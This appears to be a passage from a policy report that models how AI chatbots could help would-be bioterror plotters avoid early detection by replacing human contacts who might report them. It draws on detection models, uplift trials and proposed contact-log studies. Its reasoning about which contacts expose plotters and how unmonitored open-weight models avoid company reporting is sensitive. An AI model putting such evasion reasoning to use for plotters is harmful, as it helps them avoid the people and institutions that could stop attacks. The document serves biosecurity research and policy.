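One way to estimate e is to count the people a plotter deals with. If each contact has a 10 percent chance of leading to a report, and the contacts act independently, a plotter with five contacts has a 0.59 chance (0.9⁵) of passing unnoticed. If AI replaces three of those contacts, the chance rises to 0.81 and the risk of attack goes up by 37 percent.

But some contacts are more likely than others to call the police. Suppose the five are a lecturer, a supplier's technical desk, a forum member, a friend and a brother. The first three each have a 2 percent chance of reporting the plotter, and the last two each have a 20 percent chance. His chance of passing unnoticed is 0.60, almost the same as before. If AI replaces the first three, his chance rises only to 0.64, and the risk of attack goes up by 6 percent. The chances that the friend or the brother will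 report him apply in both cases and cancel out, so the percentage increase depends only on how likely the contacts that AI replaces were to report him.

The other way to estimate e is to look at how long a plotter is exposed. If someone notices plots at a constant rate λ per month and the early stages last T months, the chance that a plot gets through them unnoticed is exp(−λT). Estimating T requires data on how long plots last, and the best source is Kaplan's *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012). Kaplan identified 35 plots from September 2001 to June 2011, of which 28 ended in arrests and seven in attacks or attempted attacks. Court records and news reports seldom show exactly when a plot began, so he set an earliest and a latest plausible starting date for the 30 plots where he could. He estimated an average duration of 270 days, with 95 percent of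 plots lasting between 33 and 750 days.

A two-phase model fit Kaplan's data significantly better than a one-phase model. In the first phase, the plotter settles on a target and a method. In the second, he arranges the logistics and carries out the plan. In the version Kaplan preferred, each phase lasts about 135 days on average.

If the early stages last 4.5 months and the rate of discovery is 10 percent a month, the chance of getting through them undiscovered, e, is exp(−0.45), or 0.64. If AI halves the time, e rises to 0.80 and the risk of attack goes up by 25 percent. Multiplying this increase by the one from the contact model would count part of the effect twice, because some of the monthly risk of discovery comes from the same contacts.

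Kaplan's durations run until the arrest or the attack, whichever comes first, so they don't measure how long a plot would have taken if left alone or how long it stayed hidden. Kaplan counts the Fort Dix plot as lasting between nine and sixteen months, but the shop employee called the police in the same month as the earliest possible start, and the plotters were under investigation for most of that time.

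Lone plotters seem to go undetected for much longer than groups. Righetti cites a study by Smith and colleagues in which an average of 1,900 days passed between a lone attacker's first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, these figures imply monthly rates of about 1.6 percent for lone attackers and 8 percent for groups. Halving an early phase of 135 days would then raise the risk of attack by about 4 percent for lone attackers and 20 percent for groups. This calculation is crude, since the averages cover people whom police eventually arrested, and nobody knows how much plotting they did in between. It still suggests that the people most likely to rely on a chatbot are already the least likely to be caught early, so AI help would reduce early detection less in their case.

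### A race between plotters and agents

A constant rate of discovery ignores the limited number of people looking for plots. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) accounts for this limit by adapting the mathematics of customers waiting in a queue. Plots are the customers, and undercover agents or informants are the staff, who have to find the plots because plotters try to avoid detection. A plot stays undetected until the plotters attack or a free agent finds it. After finding a plot, an agent stays with it and cannot look for others until the arrest.

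In Kaplan's numerical example, people start 100 plots a year, a plot takes a year on average if nobody interferes, and there are 30 agents. About half the agents are busy at any time. The 15 or so who are free find any given plot at a rate of 1.5 a year, while plotters complete their attacks at a rate of one a year. Agents therefore find 1.5 out of every 2.5 plots, or 60 percent, in time to stop them. The other 40 plots a year all end in attacks because the model has no technical failures.

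Under Kaplan's equations, if private AI help made each plot half as easy for an available agent to find, the number of attacks would rise from 40 to about 52, or 31 percent. The increase would be larger, but agents with fewer cases have more time to search. Doubling the speed of plots while leaving detection unchanged gives exactly the same result, because the number of attacks depends only on how fast agents find plots compared with how fast plotters complete them. An AI system could therefore cause the same increase by speeding up plots, even if it replaced none of the plotters' contacts with other people.

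Kaplan's slides (2026) list four ways to reduce successful attacks: delay the plotters, improve detection, make arrests sooner after detection, and employ more agents. Private AI help would make the first two harder, and a government could respond with the other two. But adding agents brings diminishing returns. In an example from IIASA (2014), an international research institute where Kaplan presented the model, doubling the number of agents raises the detection rate from 80 to 89 percent.

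By the same arithmetic, if agents who detect 80 percent of plots became half as effective, they would detect about 67 percent, and the number they missed would rise by two thirds, from 20 in a hundred to 33. This calculation ignores the time that agents save when they have fewer cases.

These figures cover detection over the whole life of a plot, whereas private AI help mainly affects the beginning. *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots* (Kaplan, 2013) derives staffing formulas from the model, and these also assume that the chance of detecting a plot at any moment is proportional to the chance of an attack at that moment. That assumption fits a plotter who becomes more conspicuous as he gets closer to attacking, but not a clue like a strange letter to a lecturer, which may arrive months before an attack.

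### Competent and incompetent plotters

The calculations so far assume that plotters who escape notice because of AI are as likely to build a working weapon as those who already escape notice without it, but there is good reason to doubt this. Righetti argues that people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably also better at the operational side, and therefore gives them a higher chance of operational success than the general population. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores correlation between stages and does not adjust the chances at each stage for the attacker's skill.

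Suppose that 10 of 100 plotters are capable of building the weapon, and that police catch one of them early, along with 39 of the incapable plotters. If half of the remaining nine capable plotters succeed technically, and half of those pass the later stages, there are 2.25 attacks. If AI halves the share of all plotters caught early, an average of 9.5 capable plotters escape early detection instead of nine, and the number of attacks rises by about 6 percent, to 2.375.

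An analyst who knew only that AI cut the share of plotters caught early from 40 percent to 20 percent would have predicted a 33 percent increase in the risk of attack. The table compares this case with two others in which the share falls by the same amount.

| Illustrative case | Attacks without AI | Attacks with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plotters have the same 7.5% chance of technical success | 2.25 | 3.00 | 33% |
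| Police catch 1 of 10 capable plotters early | 2.25 | 2.375 | 6% |
| Police catch 6 of 10 capable plotters early | 1.00 | 1.75 | 75% |

In the second case, on average 19.5 of the 20 newly hidden plotters could never have built the weapon, so police make many fewer arrests but prevent almost as many attacks as before.

The third case is less intuitive, but it could happen if the most capable plotters are also the most connected. Someone who has trained with a terrorist group may be better at building a bomb but also more likely to contact a person whom an intelligence agency is watching. Najibullah Zazi, for example, had trained in Pakistan, and his messages overseas exposed him. Because skill at making a weapon is different from skill at staying hidden, greater competence may go with a higher chance of early detection among members of a network and a lower chance among isolated novices.

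Other models partly support the second case. Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) extended the queue model and found that agents become relatively ineffective against highly efficient terrorists. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a series of necessary steps, each easier for people with more resources and ability. When there are many steps, the attacker is probably one of the few powerful actors, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

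Technical help and concealment can therefore reinforce each other. Suppose that in the second case AI also makes one in ten of the incapable plotters capable. The number of attacks would rise from 2.25 to about 3.5 if early detection stayed the same, and to about 4.1 if AI also halved early detection. Concealment would then add 17 percent instead of 6, because some of the clumsy plotters whom police used to catch could now finish the weapon. A study that tests concealment while holding skill constant would miss this extra effect.

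### How many plotters AI companies would have to catch

Plotters who use a hosted model also run the risk that the company notices them. Let c be the chance that a company reports a plotter and the police stop him early as a result. His chance of passing the early stages is then e' × (1 − c). The risk of attack is the same as it was without AI when this equals e, so the break-even rate is:

c = 1 − e/e'

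In the first example, where e rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the break-even rate is 25 percent. If companies' reports stop more than a quarter of the plotters who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, AI lowers the risk overall. If they stop 11 percent, as in the earlier invented example of a referral process, the risk still rises, but by about 19 percent instead of 33 percent.

These rates cover all plotters, including any who use open-weight models. If half of all plotters use open-weight models, companies have to catch 50 percent of the rest to reach 25 percent overall.

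But without AI, many plotters would have used a search engine rather than contacted other people. Suppose AI replaces human contacts for only a quarter of plotters, raising their e from 0.6 to 0.8, and doesn't change how visible the rest are to other people. The average e then rises to 0.65, the risk rises by about 8 percent, and the break-even rate falls to about 8 percent.

Companies must also reach the break-even rate among capable plotters specifically. That rate is only about 5 percent in the case where police catch one capable plotter in ten, but reporting hundreds of incapable plotters would not change the number of attacks. If capable plotters mostly choose open-weight models, companies may be unable to catch even 5 percent of them.

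False reports also take up agents' time, which Kaplan modelled by including plots that turn out to be fake. His example uses suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007, when the authorities stopped an average of 66 a year and 19 succeeded. He assumed that there were 50 teams of agents and that only a tenth of the plots they pursued were real. On those assumptions, about 37 teams are following false leads at any time, four are following real plots, and nine are free to search.

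In the model, false leads have the same effect as a lower rate of detection. If reports from AI companies took up half the time agents would otherwise spend searching, every plot would become half as easy to find, including those whose plotters never used a chatbot. A company's contribution to c is therefore the number of arrests its reports lead to, minus the number agents fail to make because they are checking those reports.

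### Early tips that lead to later arrests

An early tip can help police stop a plot later even if it does not lead to an immediate arrest, so losing the tip lowers the chance of detection in both halves of the plot.

Suppose police notice 40 of 100 plotters early, stop 20 of them at once and open files on the other 20. A quarter of the plotters who continue produce a working weapon. Those with no file then have a 50 percent chance of getting through the later stages, but those with a file have only a 20 percent chance, because an officer who sees a suspicious purchase can connect it with the earlier report. This gives 8.5 attacks. If AI halves the number noticed early, police stop ten and open files on ten, and the number of attacks rises by 24 percent to 10.5.

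If the files were useless, the increase would be 12.5 percent. Counting only the plots that police stop in the early stages would therefore miss about half the effect in this example.

But an early tip has no such value if police were going to catch the plotter later anyway. A man whose supplier would certainly report his order has the same chance of attacking whether or not the lecturer reported his letter. For him, l is zero, and raising e changes only the date of his arrest. Montague (2023) argues that a highly destructive biological weapon would require a research programme with a large footprint, which intelligence agencies should look for. If such programmes are that conspicuous, hiding the early stages would do little to help the people running them.

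### More attempts and different weapons

AI could also change how many people attempt an attack. If the other terms stay the same, twice as many plots means twice as many attacks, and this effect has no cap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that help with strategy and planning could increase the number of people able to carry out a cyberattack and the number of attempts they complete in a year. In Righetti's AI scenario, people with science degrees become twice as likely to try to make a virus, but the rate is still only 0.06 per million people a year.

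Persistence may matter even more than recruitment. Righetti estimates, from case studies, surveys and a good deal of judgement, that about half of would-be biological attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about 32 percent would continue for three months and 16 percent for six. If AI cut a six-month task to three months, twice as many people would persist to the end. By comparison, halving the time in which someone might notice them produces only a 25 percent increase.

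Fear of detection may reduce the risk, since some people may never start a plot if they believe that companies read their conversations. In the first example, a 25 percent fall in the number of plots would cancel the 33 percent increase from concealment. Publicity about private models that nobody monitors could weaken this deterrent, even if few plotters ever used one.

These reactions limit what any formula with fixed probabilities can predict. Unlike a storm, a plotter may change his plan when the police change theirs. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concludes that event trees, which multiply the chances along a sequence of steps, are not enough alone to model terrorism. Kaplan (2015), in *Socially efficient detection of terror plots*, offers one way to account for plotters' reactions, using a version of the staffing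 model in which terrorists choose how often to attack, expecting the government to respond as well as it can. The simple formula is still useful for working out what follows from an assumption, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a forecast.

Plotters can also switch weapons. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI planning help makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier as well as biological attacks, so it may not make biological weapons relatively more attractive. A plotter who gets a clear account of the difficulties of a biological attack might well choose a simpler method.

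Switching to a simpler weapon can raise the number of attacks while lowering the expected harm. Suppose that a plotter has a 2 percent chance of completing a weapon that would kill 200 people, or a 50 percent chance of completing one that would kill five. If he switches to the second, he becomes 25 times as likely to attack, but the expected number of deaths falls from 4 to 2.5. A government that wants to reduce deaths therefore needs to estimate N, e, t and l separately for each kind of weapon and multiply each result by the expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues do. The simpler weapon will usually have a higher e even without AI, because the plotter has fewer reasons to consult anyone, so AI can reduce early detection by less.

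### The numbers that matter most

A 10 percent increase in any of the four terms raises the expected number of attacks by 10 percent, but AI could change some terms much more than others. For a difficult weapon, t starts close to zero and could grow many times over, and N has no upper limit. If AI greatly increases either of them, that increase will affect the total risk more than AI's effect on early detection will.

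The size of the detection effect depends on the number of capable plotters whom AI newly hides, divided by the number who already pass the early stages unnoticed. In the case where police catch one capable plotter in ten, that is 0.5 divided by 9, or 6 percent. Where they catch six in ten, it is 3 divided by 4, or 75 percent. Plotters who could not have built the weapon do not affect the ratio, even though they account for most of the early arrests.

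To estimate this ratio, a researcher would need to know what share of capable plotters police now catch early, and how many of those they catch only because of a contact that AI could replace. A plotter whose lecturer and brother both call the police wouldn't count toward the second number, because his brother would still report him if he used AI instead of the lecturer. If police catch one capable plotter in ten early and a quarter of those arrests depend on a replaceable contact, AI could raise the risk by at most about 3 percent through early concealment. If they catch six in ten and three quarters of the arrests depend on such a contact, the risk could more than double. Both cases are possible if police catch 40 percent of all plotters early.

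## How the effect on detection could be measured

Uplift studies could show which contacts with other people AI replaces, but the best-known ones don't, mainly because their participants couldn't ask outsiders for help.

### What uplift studies have recorded

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's red-team exercise. Twelve teams of three researchers each planned a biological attack over seven weeks. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

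The scores do not count the outsiders the attackers would have had to deal with. RAND also suggested that each team include someone with experience in biology, so most teams probably started with the kind of expert Tobias had to write to. When one model refused to answer detailed questions, the teams using it went back to the internet, but a real plotter might have gone to a person instead.

One team with AI avoided some of the harder biology by planning to have someone else obtain the agent. Its plan scored 4.75 for operational feasibility, compared with 3.25 for the internet-only team in the same scenario. Involving another person would have given that person a chance to call the police. The security specialists may have taken this into account, but a single score can't show whether they did.

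OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person answered five research questions about making and using a biological weapon. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points out of ten higher among the experts and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

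OpenAI also measured completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard people found the questions, but none of these outcomes measures contact with other people. The innovation score was partly relevant to detection because participants could earn credit for a new way around the screening of DNA orders, but this reflects deliberate evasion rather than a reduced need for outside help.

Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours, so they had little opportunity to consult anyone. OpenAI logged their web use, and people with GPT-4 opened fewer pages per question. This supports the sceptics' view that AI mostly replaces search engines, although participants in the trial had nothing else for it to replace. GPT-4 didn't save them time. Walsh (2024) argued that the RAND and OpenAI studies were too limited to be conclusive. Both studies also tested models that are now very old.

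The laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues reviewed is more recent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, but the AI group got further on most of the individual steps. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

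Hong and colleagues deliberately cut the novices off from other people. They blocked email and messaging apps, let participants read forums but not post on them, and supplied all the materials. This makes sense in a study of skill, because one helpful professor could have mattered more than the AI. But 71 of the 76 people without AI did not complete the core tasks. The argument about detection depends on how many of them would have asked someone for help rather than given up, which the trial can't show.

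In the trial, people with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the correct materials about as often. Models from mid-2025 therefore may not have made a novice's orders look much more competent to a supplier.

Newer studies have the same gap. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, but this finding is only about skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning trial that compared two AI models, Beam and Kimi K3, with ten novices using each. Seventeen of the 20 novices scored zero. The trial can't show what AI replaces because every participant had AI.

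*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human uplift studies by subject, sample size, design, statistical method and result, but not by whether participants could consult anyone. Chan and colleagues want future studies to measure five things separately, including troubleshooting and recovery from failure. Contact with other people is not one of the five, though novices whose experiments have just failed are probably the most likely to ask for help.

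### Logging the contacts

Researchers could fill the gap by adding a contact log to a trial like Hong and colleagues'. It would work as follows:

1. The researchers randomly assign participants to one of three groups. One has only the internet, another also has an AI model that answers everything, and the last has the internet and a model with its normal safeguards.
2. Whenever participants would turn to another person for help, they fill in a short form saying whom they would ask and what they would ask. They also say whether they would give up if they couldn't ask.
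3. A specialist working for the study answers the question a day later. If nobody answered, participants would soon stop filling in the forms, and if answers came at once, they would ask about everything.
4. The researchers count the contacts of each kind in each group.
5. They multiply each count by the chance that such a person would report the inquiry to the police, which they estimate in a separate study.

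Researchers would use the group with normal safeguards to see whether people go back to the lecturer when the AI refuses to help. The specialist's answers would make any result about skill harder to interpret, so researchers should probably run the log with separate participants.

The table gives an invented example with two groups of 100 people. Each person makes a given kind of contact at most once.

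| Contact | People who make it without AI | People who make it with AI | Chance of a report | Expected reports without AI | Expected reports with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 60 | 20 | 5% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Supplier's technical desk | 50 | 30 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Online forum | 80 | 30 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 190 | 80 | n/a | 4.8 | 1.9 |

AI cuts the number of contacts by 58 percent, which raises the number of people who go unreported from about 95 of the 100 to about 98. If everything else stays the same, the expected number of attacks rises by only 3 percent.

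If scientists reported 30 percent of such inquiries instead of 5 percent, there would be 19.8 reports without AI and 6.9 with it. AI would then raise the number of people who go unreported from about 80 to 93, and the expected number of attacks by 16 percent. The same trial can support very different conclusions depending on the report rates.

Unlike test scores, this measure can go directly into the formula for expected attacks, as long as plotters who escape detection because of AI are as capable as other plotters. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase in accuracy would be dangerous.

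Contacts would also be easier to study than success in the laboratory. Only nine people completed the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, so it could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. If 60 percent of people without AI would consult a scientist, a trial with as many participants would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 35 percent among people with AI.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding a contact log should cost relatively little. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, which would give researchers regular chances to include the log.

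A cheaper first step would be to re-examine existing records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, did this for a different purpose with the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the 2025 trial. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Researchers could search the same records for the points where people got stuck, then ask experienced scientists who a novice would normally consult at each point. The answers would be guesses rather than a count of actual contacts, but they would help researchers design the log.

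Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices. Better advice should leave fewer people stuck, so a count of contacts from 2025 would probably understate how many AI can replace now.

### How often people would report an inquiry

There is hardly any good evidence on how often sellers and scientists report suspicious requests. The EU's yearly counts of suspicious transactions include the reports sellers make but not the suspicious customers sellers fail to report, and there is no count of reports by scientists.

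Researchers could describe an inquiry to a sample of scientists and suppliers and ask how they would respond. Such a survey would be inexpensive and harmless, but people tend to overstate how responsibly they would behave, and it would not show whether people who are worried actually report it.

Researchers could get better evidence by sending suppliers and scientists mock inquiries of varying strangeness and counting how many are reported. Even 200 letters would give a rough estimate. If ten were reported, the estimated rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percent.

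Such a study would involve deceiving people who have not agreed to take part. It could frighten them, waste police time and, if officers didn't know about it, lead to an investigation of the researcher. An ethics board, lawyers and the police would need to approve it beforehand, and the researchers would have to tell the recipients afterwards that it was a study. They would also have to avoid spreading dangerous information. To reduce that risk in its trial, OpenAI checked participants' criminal records and based each question on a different agent so that nobody learned a complete process.

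A report also has to reach someone who acts on it, as the Aum Shinrikyo case showed, so a report rate of 30 percent might mean that a much smaller share of plots is stopped.

### What volunteers can't show

Volunteers growing harmless cells have no reason to fear arrest, so they will probably ask other people for help more freely than a plotter would. This would make AI seem to replace more contacts than it would in a real plot. Researchers could tell participants to imagine that every inquiry might expose them and reduce their bonus for each inquiry they make, but losing twenty dollars is a much weaker threat than prison.

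If participants work on a harmless task, their questions will also be harmless, and a scientist who receives one will have no reason to call the police. Researchers would therefore have to judge how alarming the equivalent question about a weapon would be. Participants playing attackers would ask more realistic questions, but collecting those questions and the answers would be more dangerous.

The log would miss leakage, because volunteers have no attack to confess to, so it could not show whether a chatbot keeps a plotter from confiding in his brother. It also could not show whether the people who stop asking others for help are the ones capable of finishing a weapon, although researchers could at least compare the contacts of participants who did well with those of participants who did badly.

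AI companies are also observers, but Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers turned off. In a trial with normal safeguards, the company could check which participants its software flagged and which its reviewers would have referred to the police. Those referrals would add a row to the table, and they might outweigh the lost reports from scientists.

### Court records before and after chatbots

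Court records show what real plotters did. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes between testing how well an AI system does something harmful and observing whether people use it that way. It warns that observations are selective when people try to keep their behaviour secret.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so researchers could compare plots from before and after that year. For each one, they would record the first clue, the stage at which police discovered the plot, and whether the plotter had asked anyone for technical help. PIRUS-Plots already covers how police learned of plots and when, but its cases end in 2021.

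The comparison would need a very large number of cases. If technical questions used to expose 5 percent of known plots and AI halved this share, researchers would need about 900 plots from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The two periods together would require more plots than PIRUS-Plots contains for 32 years.

Other things changed over the same years. Lone plotting and the use of informants were both increasing before chatbots arrived, and few plotters would have switched to AI as soon as it was available. If AI does hide plots, many of those it hides will never reach a court. A fall in early discoveries might mean that AI was hiding plotters or that fewer people were plotting.

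Comparing people who carried out attacks with people whom police stopped, in the same years and with the same kind of weapon, might be more useful. Most attacks come to light even if nobody noticed the plot beforehand. If AI helps plotters avoid detection, AI use should be more common among the attackers. Investigators would have to search for AI use equally carefully in both groups. Even then, a difference could arise because AI had made the attackers more skilled. Comparing users of hosted and open-weight models would help separate these explanations, but there are probably too few known cases to do that yet.

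### Forecasts and risk models

Asking experts is quicker, but their record on this subject is poor. Before the results of the 2025 trial were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a history of accurate predictions) greatly overestimated how many participants in each group would complete the core tasks. They expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to do so.

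The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. They could answer a similar question about detection, such as how much the risk would rise if a trial found that AI halved the number of inquiries to scientists. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the wet lab trial's results and each other's forecasts, so forecasting would probably work better after a contact study than in place of one.

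Risk models need the same data. Righetti's and Kaplan's models could both include an effect of AI on detection, but for now the modeller would have to guess its size.

### Safety frameworks and the GAO review

None of the thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, lists a lower chance of getting caught as a harm. OpenAI's wording about amplifying existing pathways to harm is broad enough to include it, because an unnoticed plotter is more likely to reach the end of one. But OpenAI's 2024 trial, which it presented as part of its work on its safety framework, compared the model only with the internet. The comparison left out people a plotter might otherwise ask for help, such as a lecturer, so the trial would have found no added risk from a model that only replaced her.

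Companies wouldn't need a new threshold to follow GovAI's recommendation to consider detection. They could add a contact log to the trials they already run or pay for, and publish the results alongside those on skill. A large fall in contacts would be a reason to monitor a hosted model more closely. It would be a stronger reason for caution about releasing the model's weights, since a company can't add monitoring after release.

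The American government may be able to get better data. On 17 March 2026, August Pfluger, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's counterterrorism subcommittee, asked GAO to examine extremists' use of AI. Besides the question about work with technology companies, he asked how AI has changed both extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities and federal efforts to prevent them. His letter sets no deadline. GAO covertly tested chatbots in response to a separate request, and that test did not examine how agencies detect plots.

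A review along the lines of Pfluger's letter could ask the FBI how many inquiries and tips ended with a visit from an agent and no charges, a number that court records don't provide. If scientists and suppliers stop plots by reporting strange questions, many of those cases would be included in that number. GAO could also ask whether the number of these reports has fallen since chatbots became common, and whether referrals from AI companies have replaced them.
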